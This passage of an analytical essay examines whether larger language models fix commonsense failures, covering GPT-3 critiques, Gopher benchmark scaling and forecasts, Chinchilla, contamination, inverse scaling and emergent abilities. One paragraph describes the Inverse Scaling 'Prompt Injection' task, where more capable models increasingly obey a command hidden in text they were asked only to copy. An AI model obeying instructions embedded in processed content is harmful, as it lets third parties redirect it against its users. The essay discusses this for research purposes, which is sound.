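Other people blamed the prompts. Gwern argued that a good answer shows that a model has some piece of knowledge, but a bad one may only show that the prompt was poor. In one of Marcus's stories, someone leaves their keys in a pub, goes home and then says, "My keys are now". The newer GPT-3 completed the sentence by putting them in a purse. Alexander marked this wrong but noted that the word "now" suggests the keys have moved. He rewrote the story as a plain question and answer, and the model's answer put the keys on the table in the bar.

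The marking of the 2020 set attracted similar complaints. In one prompt, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbor to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. One blogger pointed out that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. It's unclear what a sensible continuation of an absurd prompt would look like, so I would not count that answer against the model.

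The AI researcher Joscha Bach had said that it was unfair to question GPT-3 without context, such as an opening line announcing the most correct answers possible. Davis (2022) tested this objection with further examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*. One names the members of two clubs and asks who belongs to the Black club but not the Green one. The answer is Bob and Carol, but GPT-3 gave only Carol. The question is clear, so poor wording can't fully explain GPT-3's failures.

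GPT-3's answers still depended heavily on wording. Davis asked when Sally's dead cow would be alive again, adding the phrase "Let's think step by step", which was known to improve GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 proposed burying the cow and waiting nine months for a new one. But when he asked whether a cow called Bess, who had died the day before, would *ever* be alive again, it said no. Both sides could fairly cite these answers. GPT-3 could get the question right, but not when the wording assumed that the cow would come back, and users can't rely on a model if they have to know the answer to phrase the question.

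OpenAI put off Marcus and Davis's requests for access to GPT-3 in 2020, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They called the company's conduct a serious breach of scientific ethics and said it had limited them to a comparatively small number of examples. Marcus later wrote that such testing could give them "a pretty good hunch" but couldn't make every illustration solid. The limited access excuses their having recorded each prompt only once or twice in 2020, but Marcus was also conceding that some of the failures they published were unstable. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to the public in November 2021, but in 2022 Davis and Marcus still ran each prompt only once.

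The two of them called the 2020 totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be difficult and kept no record of those they discarded. They also firmly discouraged researchers from using the set to measure progress, but they used it that way themselves when they reran it two years later. Still, comparing two models on the same prompts is more defensible than treating 45% as a grade.

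### One five-year-old

In his follow-up post, Alexander asked a five-year-old girl the same questions. She scored 11 out of 15 (73%), and GPT-3 scored 9.5 (63%).

He argued that wrong answers to such questions don't prove that some faculty is missing. A five-year-old reasons worse than an adult but has all the same parts of the brain. If her mistakes don't show that she lacks a model of the world, a machine's mistakes alone don't show that it lacks one. That seems right to me, whatever her exact score was.

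The comparison of scores is much weaker evidence, and it doesn't justify concluding that GPT-3 reasoned almost as well as a five-year-old. Alexander tested only one child, and he asked and marked the questions himself. Several questions call for knowledge that many small children don't have, such as what hydrochloric acid is or what people speak in Mykonos, so she may have lost points because she didn't know the facts, whereas GPT-3 lost them because its answers were muddled. The questions were also on the list because earlier models had failed them, and nobody had searched for questions that this girl would fail.

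### A base rate for single questions

The retests give three estimates of how often a newer model corrects a published failure. Each has a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well.

| Past failures | Retested on | Corrected | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's 15, on his strict marking | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 9 | 60% | 36% to 80% |
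| The same 15 | GPT-4, 2023 | 15 | 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Prompts that GPT-3 failed in every recorded run in 2020 | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | 6 of 22 | 27% | 13% to 48% |

The estimates differ so much partly because some retests compared models that were further apart in capability than others. Alexander's nine GPT-2 prompts were retested on GPT-3, which has a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. The 22 prompts in the last row were used to compare only two versions of GPT-3. They are also harder, because they exclude any question that GPT-3 happened to get right in its other run.

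I estimate that a randomly chosen failure on one of these lists has a 25% to 60% chance of being corrected after one upgrade, and probably more than an 80% chance after about three years. These ranges allow for luck, but not for the fact that all the prompts come from the same two critics and all the models from one company. Anyone with access to a current model could improve these estimates by running all 80 prompts several times.

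Even a precise base rate for single questions would be little guide to how the model handles *kinds* of question. The newer GPT-3 got the cookie question right but couldn't add up the frogs, so it had not learned to count reliably. On the six prompts about keeping track of people and objects, GPT-3 had been right every time on three in 2020, and the newer version got five right. On the four arithmetic prompts, however, the number of right answers fell from two to one. The newer version failed all four questions about eclipses seen from the Moon, and failed them again when Davis added "Let's think step by step". These groups are tiny, but they show why one can't assume that a corrected example is representative of similar questions.

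Critics also have an unlimited supply of new questions. If a model answers 95% of some kind of question correctly, a critic who tries 50 of them will find at least one failure 92% of the time. Even if the model answers 99% correctly, the critic will find a failure 39% of the time. So later models can correct nearly every failure on an old list while critics keep finding new ones with little effort, as Alexander and Marcus each said.

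For this reason, a new failure means more when the critic reports how many questions it took to find it. Davis partly did this in 2022, when he described his new examples as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten right answers to variations on one story about two children who go for a walk and see a cat.

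## Commonsense scores measured across model sizes

The retests compared models that differed in size, training data and methods all at once. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had six models that differed in little besides size. It had trained them all on the same text, and they ranged from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion. In 2021 Hoffmann and colleagues tested all six on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQa and PIQA.

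They ran the tests zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompts, and scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens. Averaging can change which option wins. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of one option probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the two tokens of a shorter option 0.1 and 0.3. The averages are −1.54 and −1.75, so the longer option wins, even though the model is three times as likely to write the shorter one.

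| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 28.0 | 51.3 | 42.0 | 62.6 |
| 117 million | 33.5 | 52.0 | 43.7 | 65.5 |
| 417 million | 44.1 | 52.2 | 45.6 | 70.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 56.7 | 58.1 | 46.9 | 74.4 |
| 7.1 billion | 69.5 | 64.6 | 48.1 | 77.4 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 79.1 | 71.1 | 50.2 | 80.5 |
| People | 95.6 | 94 | 84 to 87 | 94.9 |

Every score rises with each increase in model size, which is good evidence that size alone helps, but the gains vary a lot between benchmarks. Gopher is over 6,000 times as large as the smallest model, and it scored 51 points higher on HellaSwag but only 8 points higher on Social IQa, where it was still more than 30 points below people.

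### Choosing an answer without the question

A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this with an answer-only baseline, in which the model scored the options with the question removed. In one Social IQa item, Tracy takes Jesse's students on a field trip and pays for everyone, and the options describe Tracy as giving, selfish or very generous. The answer-only version contains just those descriptions. If the options contain no clues to the answer, the model should do no better than chance.

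| Gopher's score on | Chance | Answer-only | With the question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 22.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 50.8 | 71.1 | 20.3 |
| Social IQa | 33.3 | 36.3 | 50.2 | 13.9 |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.2 | 80.5 | 7.3 |

On PIQA, Gopher got most of the way to its normal score when given only the answer choices. Larger models also did better on this answer-only test. From the smallest model to Gopher, the answer-only score on HellaSwag rose by 31 points, while the normal score rose by 51. On PIQA, the answer-only score rose by 13 points, compared with 18 for the normal score. It rose by only 2 points on WinoGrande, compared with 20, and by less than 1 on Social IQa, compared with 8.

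Hoffmann and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by the difference between the two scores. They say this difference grew substantially with size on WinoGrande and less on the other three benchmarks, but that doesn't match their own numbers for HellaSwag. Its difference grew from 2.2 points to 22.1, slightly more than WinoGrande's, which grew from 2.8 to 20.3. HellaSwag looks worse only at the last step, from 7.1 billion parameters to 280 billion, which added 3 points to its difference and 8 to WinoGrande's.

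I also think subtracting the whole answer-only score is a little harsh. One of the wrong endings in the dog-washing story has the woman use a hose to keep the dog from getting soapy. If a model gives this ending a low probability, the reason may be the clumsy phrasing, but it may also be something the model has learned about hoses, and we can't tell which from the answer-only score. WinoGrande avoids this problem because its answer-only scores stay near 50% at every size, so I would trust its figures most as a measure of the effect of size.

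Scores also depended on how researchers ran the tests. Hoffmann and colleagues tried different scoring formulas and prompt wordings with the model of about 7 billion parameters. Going from the worst combination to the best raised the HellaSwag score from 50.8% to 70.5% and the PIQA score from 62.5% to 78.7%, but raised the WinoGrande score by only 2.3 points. Other researchers had reported a Social IQa score of 41.1% for GPT-2, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 46.7% from the same model when they rescored it. That 5.6-point difference exceeds the gain from making a DeepMind model 200 times larger, from 1.4 billion parameters to 280 billion.

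### The forecast of human-level scores

Hoffmann and colleagues went on to ask how large a model would have to be to match people. They assumed that accuracy is a straight line in the logarithm of the number of parameters, *N*:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *N*

Here *b* is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in model size. Fitting this line to the six WinoGrande scores gives a *b* of 5.7. At Gopher's size the line is at 71.5%, which is 22.5 points below the human score of 94%. Closing that gap would take about 3.9 tenfold increases, or a model some 8,000 times as large as Gopher. The same calculation works for the other benchmarks.

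| Benchmark | Points per tenfold increase | Human score used | Size from the refitted line | Size that Hoffmann and colleagues gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 95 | 1.5 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| PIQA | 4.8 | 95 | 99 trillion | 102 trillion |
| WinoGrande | 5.7 | 94 | 2,300 trillion | over 2,000 trillion |
| Social IQa | 2.1 | 84 | about 2 × 10²⁷ | over 10¹⁸ |

The refitted sizes agree with the published ones except on Social IQa, where the fitted line reaches 84% at about 10²⁷ parameters, a billion times the published figure of "over 10¹⁸". The most likely explanation is that the published figure omits the word "billion", since 10²⁷ parameters is 10¹⁸ billion.

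Only the HellaSwag estimate, 1.4 trillion parameters, described a model that anyone could hope to build soon, and it rests on a poor fit. The fitted line gives 84.8% at Gopher's size, almost 6 points more than Gopher scored, because progress had already slowed. Between the two largest models, HellaSwag accuracy rose by only 6 points per tenfold increase in parameters. If accuracy kept rising from Gopher's score at that rate, a model would need about 120 trillion parameters to match the human score.

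When the line is nearly flat, small changes in the scores greatly change the forecast model size. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the models few-shot, with up to 64 solved examples in the prompt. This barely changed most results, but it raised Gopher's score on Social IQa from 50.2% to 57.5%, while the smallest model did slightly worse. The line through these few-shot scores reaches 84% at about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, which is still implausibly large but more than 30 billion times smaller than the zero-shot forecast for the same six models on the same questions. Because the forecast depends so heavily on the prompt, we can conclude from it only that Social IQa scores were rising slowly.

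Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size alone was unlikely to close the gap in the near future. They suggested training models explicitly on common sense, teaching them from images as well as text, or giving them a physical body.

### Later models compared with the line

Later base models, which have only been pre-trained, can be used to check the fitted line. The table gives their scores, with the line's value for each model's size in brackets.

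| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQa | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 78.9 (81.9) | 70.2 (70.3) | – | 81.0 (81.9) |
| MT-NLG (2021) | 530 billion | 80.2 (88.7) | 73.0 (73.1) | – | 82.0 (84.2) |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 80.8 (76.2) | 74.9 (68.1) | 51.3 (49.7) | 81.8 (80.0) |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 8 billion | – | 75.7 (62.7) | 49.5 (47.7) | 81.0 (75.6) |
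| Llama 3 (2024) | 70 billion | – | 83.5 (68.1) | 52.2 (49.7) | 83.8 (80.0) |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | – | 82.2 (72.4) | 53.7 (51.3) | 85.6 (83.7) |
| Nemotron 4 (2024) | 340 billion | – | 89.5 (72.0) | – | – |

The scores for the first three models come from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and the rest come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

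GPT-3 and MT-NLG come from the same period as Gopher, when developers trained most large models on about the same amount of text. On WinoGrande, both score within 0.1 points of the line, although Hoffmann and colleagues didn't use them to fit it. On HellaSwag and PIQA, both score below it. So the forecast was about right or too optimistic as long as developers changed little except the number of parameters.

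From 2022 on, the scores are above the line, and on WinoGrande they are far above it. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Gopher on WinoGrande by more than 4 points, at one thirty-fifth of the size. On the line, that score corresponds to 1.5 trillion parameters, and Nemotron's 89.5% corresponds to about 380 trillion, over 1,000 times as many as Nemotron has. But on PIQA and Social IQa, the largest Llama beat the line by only about 2 points. I wouldn't read much into a 2-point gap, because Gopher's scores differ by up to 1.3 points between DeepMind's two papers, and the Llama paper leaves details such as the number of worked examples to an online repository.

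Size also made less difference within the Llama 3 family than it had within DeepMind's. On WinoGrande, the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter models have statistically indistinguishable scores, each with a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Scores had risen at every model size, including the small ones.

Some of the rise could come from contamination. Meta's researchers flagged a test question if enough of its text was in eight-token sequences that also occurred in the training data, then compared the score on all questions with the score on the unflagged ones. They flagged 55% of PIQA and estimated that the overlap had added 8.1 points to the largest model's score. For HellaSwag, which is not among the commonsense benchmarks whose scores they report, they flagged 85% and estimated a gain of 14.3 points. Subtracting the full 8.1 points from the PIQA score is probably too large a correction,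 and would put the 405-billion-parameter model below Gopher. PIQA's tasks come from a public website of household instructions and many HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow, so the overlap may often be with the original articles rather than the test questions. The flagged questions may also be easier for other reasons. On WinoGrande, where the forecast was furthest off, the researchers flagged only 6% of the questions and found no gain.

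The HellaSwag results are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists 86.1% for the first Llama model with 65 billion parameters and 87.3% for Llama 2 with 70 billion. The line gives about 76% for both. A contamination effect as large as the one Meta's researchers estimated for Llama 3 would be enough to account for the difference. The same survey ranks OpenAI's GPT-4 highest on HellaSwag, and the Llama paper reports 87.5% for it on WinoGrande. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare those results with the line, because the company hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size.

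None of the base models in the table matched people on WinoGrande, PIQA or Social IQa. Later reasoning models probably come close on WinoGrande at least. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a single capability number for each of 179 models from their scores on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande at zero, so their formula predicts a WinoGrande score of

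1 / (1 + *e*^(−*C*))

for a model with capability *C*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has a *C* of 2.51 at its highest setting, which gives 92%. This is an estimate rather than a test result, and probably a cautious one, since the formula gives GPT-4 only 83%, about 4 points less than it scored. Ho and colleagues themselves expected o3 to ace the benchmark.

The forecast was about what would happen if models grew and nothing else changed, and the models closest to that description fit it. But anyone who took it as a reason to expect little progress on WinoGrande from text-trained models was proved wrong within about three years. Developers found ways to improve base models without thousands of trillions of parameters or the bodies that Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested.

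### More text for each parameter

The forecast's least realistic assumption was that models would grow while their training data stayed the same. DeepMind had trained every model size on the same dataset, so the fitted line describes only that case. Large models at the time typically trained on about 300 billion tokens, which for Gopher was roughly one token per parameter. With that much data, a model with 2,000 trillion parameters would have had one token for every 6,700 parameters.

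DeepMind's researchers soon tested the alternative. The computation needed for training is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With the same computation, one can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. From over 400 training runs, the researchers concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, and that Gopher was much too large for its budget. They then built Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The formula gives about 5 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla.

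*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Chinchilla scored 4.8 points higher than Gopher on WinoGrande, 1.6 higher on HellaSwag and 0.7 higher on Social IQa, and that the two tied on PIQA. Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size, and the difference between DeepMind's two largest models suggests that it should have scored about 2.5 points lower than Gopher on WinoGrande and 3.6 lower on HellaSwag. Chinchilla's extra training text therefore added about 7 points on WinoGrande and 5 on HellaSwag, but only 1 or 2 on PIQA and Social IQa.

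This comparison is the best available for separating the effect of data from that of parameters on these benchmarks, but the separation is imperfect. Chinchilla was also trained with a different algorithm for adjusting the parameters, a different way of splitting text into tokens and a slightly different mixture of sources. The comparison includes only two large models because training more would have cost too much.

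Developers have since gone well past 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers therefore deliberately train some small models on far more text than the ratio recommends. The extra text is probably a large part of why Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters could overtake Gopher on WinoGrande.

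The content of the training text matters as well as the amount. *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025) includes a new set of HellaSwag-style questions in Chinese. Llama 3 scored 58% on them with 8 billion parameters and 65% with 70 billion. Baichuan2, from a Chinese developer, outscored both with 67% and only 7 billion parameters, presumably because its training text contained far more Chinese.

### Scores that log-probability may understate

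Social IQa scores hardly rose between Gopher, at 50.2%, and the largest Llama, at 53.7%, even though the Llama model had about 40% more parameters and benefited from two and a half years of improvements in training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes commonsense benchmarks as "likely saturated", but people score at least 84% on Social IQa, so the description makes sense only if something other than lack of knowledge holds the models' scores down. Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason, and the scoring method may be another.

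When Hoffmann and colleagues wrote, UNICORN held the record on all four benchmarks, with 93.9% on HellaSwag, 91.3% on WinoGrande, 90.1% on PIQA and 83.2% on Social IQa. It had 11 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth as many as Gopher, and its developers had trained it further on six commonsense datasets, including those belonging to these benchmarks. A high Social IQa score therefore never required 10²⁷ parameters, or even 10¹². But the scores don't show that a small model had human common sense, because the extra training could also have taught it the benchmarks' surface cues.

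Base models may do badly on Social IQa partly because its answers are oddly phrased. They were harder for Gopher to predict than the answers of any other benchmark in the study, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed its 7-point gain from worked examples to the phrasing. Average log-probability measures how natural a sentence looks to the model as well as how sensible it is, so a correct but clumsy answer can score below a fluent wrong one. One remedy is to subtract the option's log-probability without the question, so that the score reflects only how much more likely the question makes the option.

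Testers score reasoning models on the answers they write out. They don't infer each choice from token probabilities, as they did with Gopher, and often couldn't, because many companies don't reveal those probabilities to outsiders. A rise from Gopher's scores to a reasoning model's would therefore reflect both better models and a better testing method.

### How much of the improvement scale explains

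Whether scale fixed the errors depends on how scale is measured. WinoGrande accuracy rose by 11 points between Gopher and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. If the fitted line is right about the effect of size, the extra parameters account for about 1 of those points. The claim that models with more parameters fixed the errors is therefore right for the period up to 2021 and mostly wrong for the years that followed. Training computation is a broader measure than parameter count, because it also grows when a developer trains on more text.

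Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of computation on capability from other causes. They first estimated how much capability extra computation adds by comparing models within Llama families, whose members share a training recipe but differ in computation. Then they measured how much more capable the leading models became each year than their computation would predict. They attribute the difference to algorithmic progress, in which they include better data selection.

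On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and algorithmic progress alone would have produced about 0.3. This suggests that better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement and more computation for the rest. With better methods, the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. The share due to methods could be anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. The estimate also covers many kinds of benchmark, including difficult mathematics and programming, so it may not hold for commonsense questions.

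In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish also said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms and not only from more computation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some of the most capable models anywhere, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had assumed. That could still be well over 100 times what Gopher took, so the figure doesn't show that computation had stopped mattering.

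OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the two models' capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, o3 is 0.74 units ahead, or about 16 months of progress at the average rate. The gain isn't purely one of method, because reinforcement learning also needs computation, but little of it comes from better text prediction.

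Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of improvement to April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. Pre-training has improved too. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so the result provides little evidence about commonsense, and it doesn't show whether the loss fell because of more computation or better methods.

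There may be no exact way to divide gains between scale and method. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at any scale, and they say they lack the data to check this. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that save more as training runs grow. In a hypothetical example, a design that runs only part of the network for each token makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer who adopts such a design while scaling up gains more than the two changes would bring separately, and whether to credit the extra gain to scale or to method is a matter of convention.

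## How far benchmark scores can be predicted from scale

Scores on the four commonsense benchmarks rose with every increase in the size of DeepMind's models, so the only open question was how fast they would rise. Larger models have done worse on some other tasks, and a base rate for how often scale fixes a failure has to include those tasks.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a group of researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for examples of this pattern, known as inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, in which each entrant submitted at least 300 questions of one kind, with a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them. The organisers then tried the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to check that the pattern wasn't specific to GPT-3. For the winning tasks, they also had crowd workers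 answer a sample of questions, because an answer key that marked right answers as wrong could also produce inverse scaling. The workers agreed with the key at least 98% of the time.

Eleven of the 99 submissions won a third prize. None won a first or second prize, in many cases because the entrants hadn't shown that the failure would matter in practice.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size grows | GPT-4 |
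|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo | Falls, then rises | – |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word, which the prompt supplies | Falls, then rises | Below chance |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Falls | – |
| Prompt Injection | Copy or capitalise a sentence without obeying the command in it | Falls | – |
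| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid deduction (if John has a pet, it's a dog; he has no dog; so he has no pet) | Falls, then rises | Near-perfect |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern of symbols | Falls | Mixed |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Falls, then rises | – |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Falls, then rises | – |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Falls | Good |
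| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an easy equation after examples that nearly all have the same answer | Rises | Near-perfect |

McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models do worse on some tasks. One is that larger models remember their training text better. If the prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", a larger model is more likely to write "fonder" instead. Another is that models imitate human mistakes, which probably explains Modus Tollens, since people often get that deduction wrong too. A third is that worked examples can mislead the model. In Hindsight Neglect, every bet with good odds in the examples also happens to win.

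The fourth cause is that the real task contains an easier one, which a model may perform instead. In one NeQA item, the task is to choose what a beagle is not, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A small model answers more or less at random. A larger one associates beagles with dogs but fails to account for the "not", so it picks "dog" with confidence and scores below chance on such items. If this explanation is right, a still larger model should handle the "not" correctly, and accuracy should recover.

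Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) soon tested this in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* by running the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about 4.5 times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores on six tasks fell and then rose, while scores on Repetitive Algebra rose throughout. The other four tasks still showed inverse scaling.

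That makes seven reversals out of eleven, but on four of the six U-shaped tasks, the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest. Changing the prompt helped more. When Wei and colleagues added a single solved example, the four tasks that had not reversed no longer showed inverse scaling. When the example also included the reasoning, PaLM got almost every Modus Tollens question right at every size, though Redefine barely improved.

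GPT-4's results cover six of the tasks, and it did well on four. One was Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen with size across three GPT-3 models and fallen again with GPT-3.5. Extending that trend would have predicted a further fall, but GPT-4 scored 100%. It did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, though. Most of these tasks are probably easy now for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps without being asked, but this is an inference from what worked for PaLM.

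Prompt Injection is the most likely exception. The smallest models could not copy the sentence. Performance improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training computation, then fell as models became able to follow the command hidden in the text. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to persist because models receive instructions and other text in the same stream. They suggested training models to tell the two apart. Getting better at following instructions makes models more prone to this failure, so there is less reason to expect scale alone to fix it.

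None of this shows how common inverse scaling is among tasks in general, because the entrants were searching for it and the organisers had planned to award only ten third prizes. The contest does provide a set of trends that looked consistent across several developers' models, most of which changed direction within one further step in scale.

### BIG-bench and its harder successors

BIG-bench provides a broader sample, with over 200 tasks from researchers at OpenAI, Google and many other institutions. Its creators scored tasks on two measures, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). Linearity is high when results improve steadily with model size, and "breakthroughness" is high when they improve only once a model is large enough.

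In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted scores against pretraining loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study, including some from BIG-bench. Scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they fell, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

The 39% figure depends on the experiment as well as the tasks. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and Lourie and colleagues show three whose trends differed between the two. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, went up and down in the first study, which used fewer answer options, but rose steadily in the second. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models in that study were too similar in loss. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular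 over a wider range of models.

BIG-bench also produced a better list of model failures than critics had, because its compilers chose the tasks by a fixed rule. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) describes how they built BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) in 2022. They removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores, or no simple way to mark answers. Then they removed every task on which the best model had beaten the average human rater. The 23 remaining tasks include working out dates and counting objects. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists others, including recommending films and judging whether statements about sports are plausible.

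*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by February 2025, 28 months after BBH appeared, leading models had near-perfect scores on many of these tasks. "Many" is not a count, but it suggests that later models corrected a large share of the failures in a set that nobody had picked by hand. Model size doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the original failures came from models that had to answer directly, and some later gains surely came from letting models write out their reasoning.

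Kazemi and colleagues replaced each BBH task with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. According to *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), even the strongest reasoning models get only modest scores on the new set, BBEH. Models quickly reached high scores on BBH, so that description may already be out of date. BBEH's totals are also kept low by its scoring rule, an adjusted harmonic mean that gives most weight to a model's worst tasks. Predicting a BBEH score therefore largely means predicting how a model will do on those tasks. For example, a model that scored 90% on 22 tasks and 5% on the last would have an ordinary average of 86% but a plain harmonic mean of only 52%.

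### Sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, the failure of several successively larger models at a task is almost no evidence that the next one will fail too.

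In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. Suppose a question takes ten steps and earns a point only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer correct | 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

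If a question takes ten steps and every step must be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to its score, while raising it from 80% to 99% adds 80. On a test of 200 such questions, the model at 50% would most likely get none right and score the same as a model that couldn't do a single step. If the tester gave credit for each correct step, the model's progress would be visible long before the jump in its score.

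Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in the same way, since only the top-ranked option counts. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 45% and still score nothing on the question because a wrong answer has 50%. A small further change then makes its answer correct. Modus Tollens is an extreme case because the correct answer to every question is "Yes". A slight shift in preference towards "No" can therefore take a model from 100% to 0%, and most of the models in the contest scored close to 0% or 100%.

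Schaeffer's explanation makes jumps less mysterious but no less important, because someone who needs the sum of a column of figures gains little from a model that gets most of the digits right. The explanation also doesn't cover every case. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity. The 2025 survey describes one kind that remains. When researchers train several copies of a model from different random starting points, some copies acquire an ability and others don't, with few in between. The average over many copies rises gradually with scale, but a developer who trains only one large model may get either result.

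### Forecasting from computation

The simplest forecasting method is to collect scores from models whose training computation is known, plot them against the logarithm of that computation, and extend a fitted curve to larger amounts of computation. The curve is usually sigmoid (S-shaped) because scores start near chance, climb, and level off near 100%. The straight line that DeepMind's researchers fitted to model size is a cruder version of this method.

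In 2024, David Owen fitted sigmoid curves to the benchmark scores of public models from several developers. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, he found that scores can be predicted moderately well from computation, but are especially hard to predict before a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve.

Scores collected in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) show both the success and the difficulty of predicting performance from scale. They include scores for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same amount of text. A straight line fitted to the HellaSwag scores of five of the smaller Pythia models, against the logarithm of computation, gives 73% for the largest, which used over four times as much computation as any of the five. Its actual score was 70%.

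On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, the Pythia models scored between 24% and 27%, although the largest took over 160 times as much computation as the smallest. Extending that flat line would have predicted the next Pythia score very well, but not the 79% that Llama 3 scored with 70 billion parameters.

Mixing models from different developers adds another source of error. The models below took fairly similar amounts of computation to train.

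| Model | Training operations | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, 7 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²² | 28% | 72% |
| OPT, 66 billion | 7.1 × 10²² | 27% | 70% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 44% | 74% |
| Yi, 6 billion | 10.8 × 10²² | 64% | 74% |

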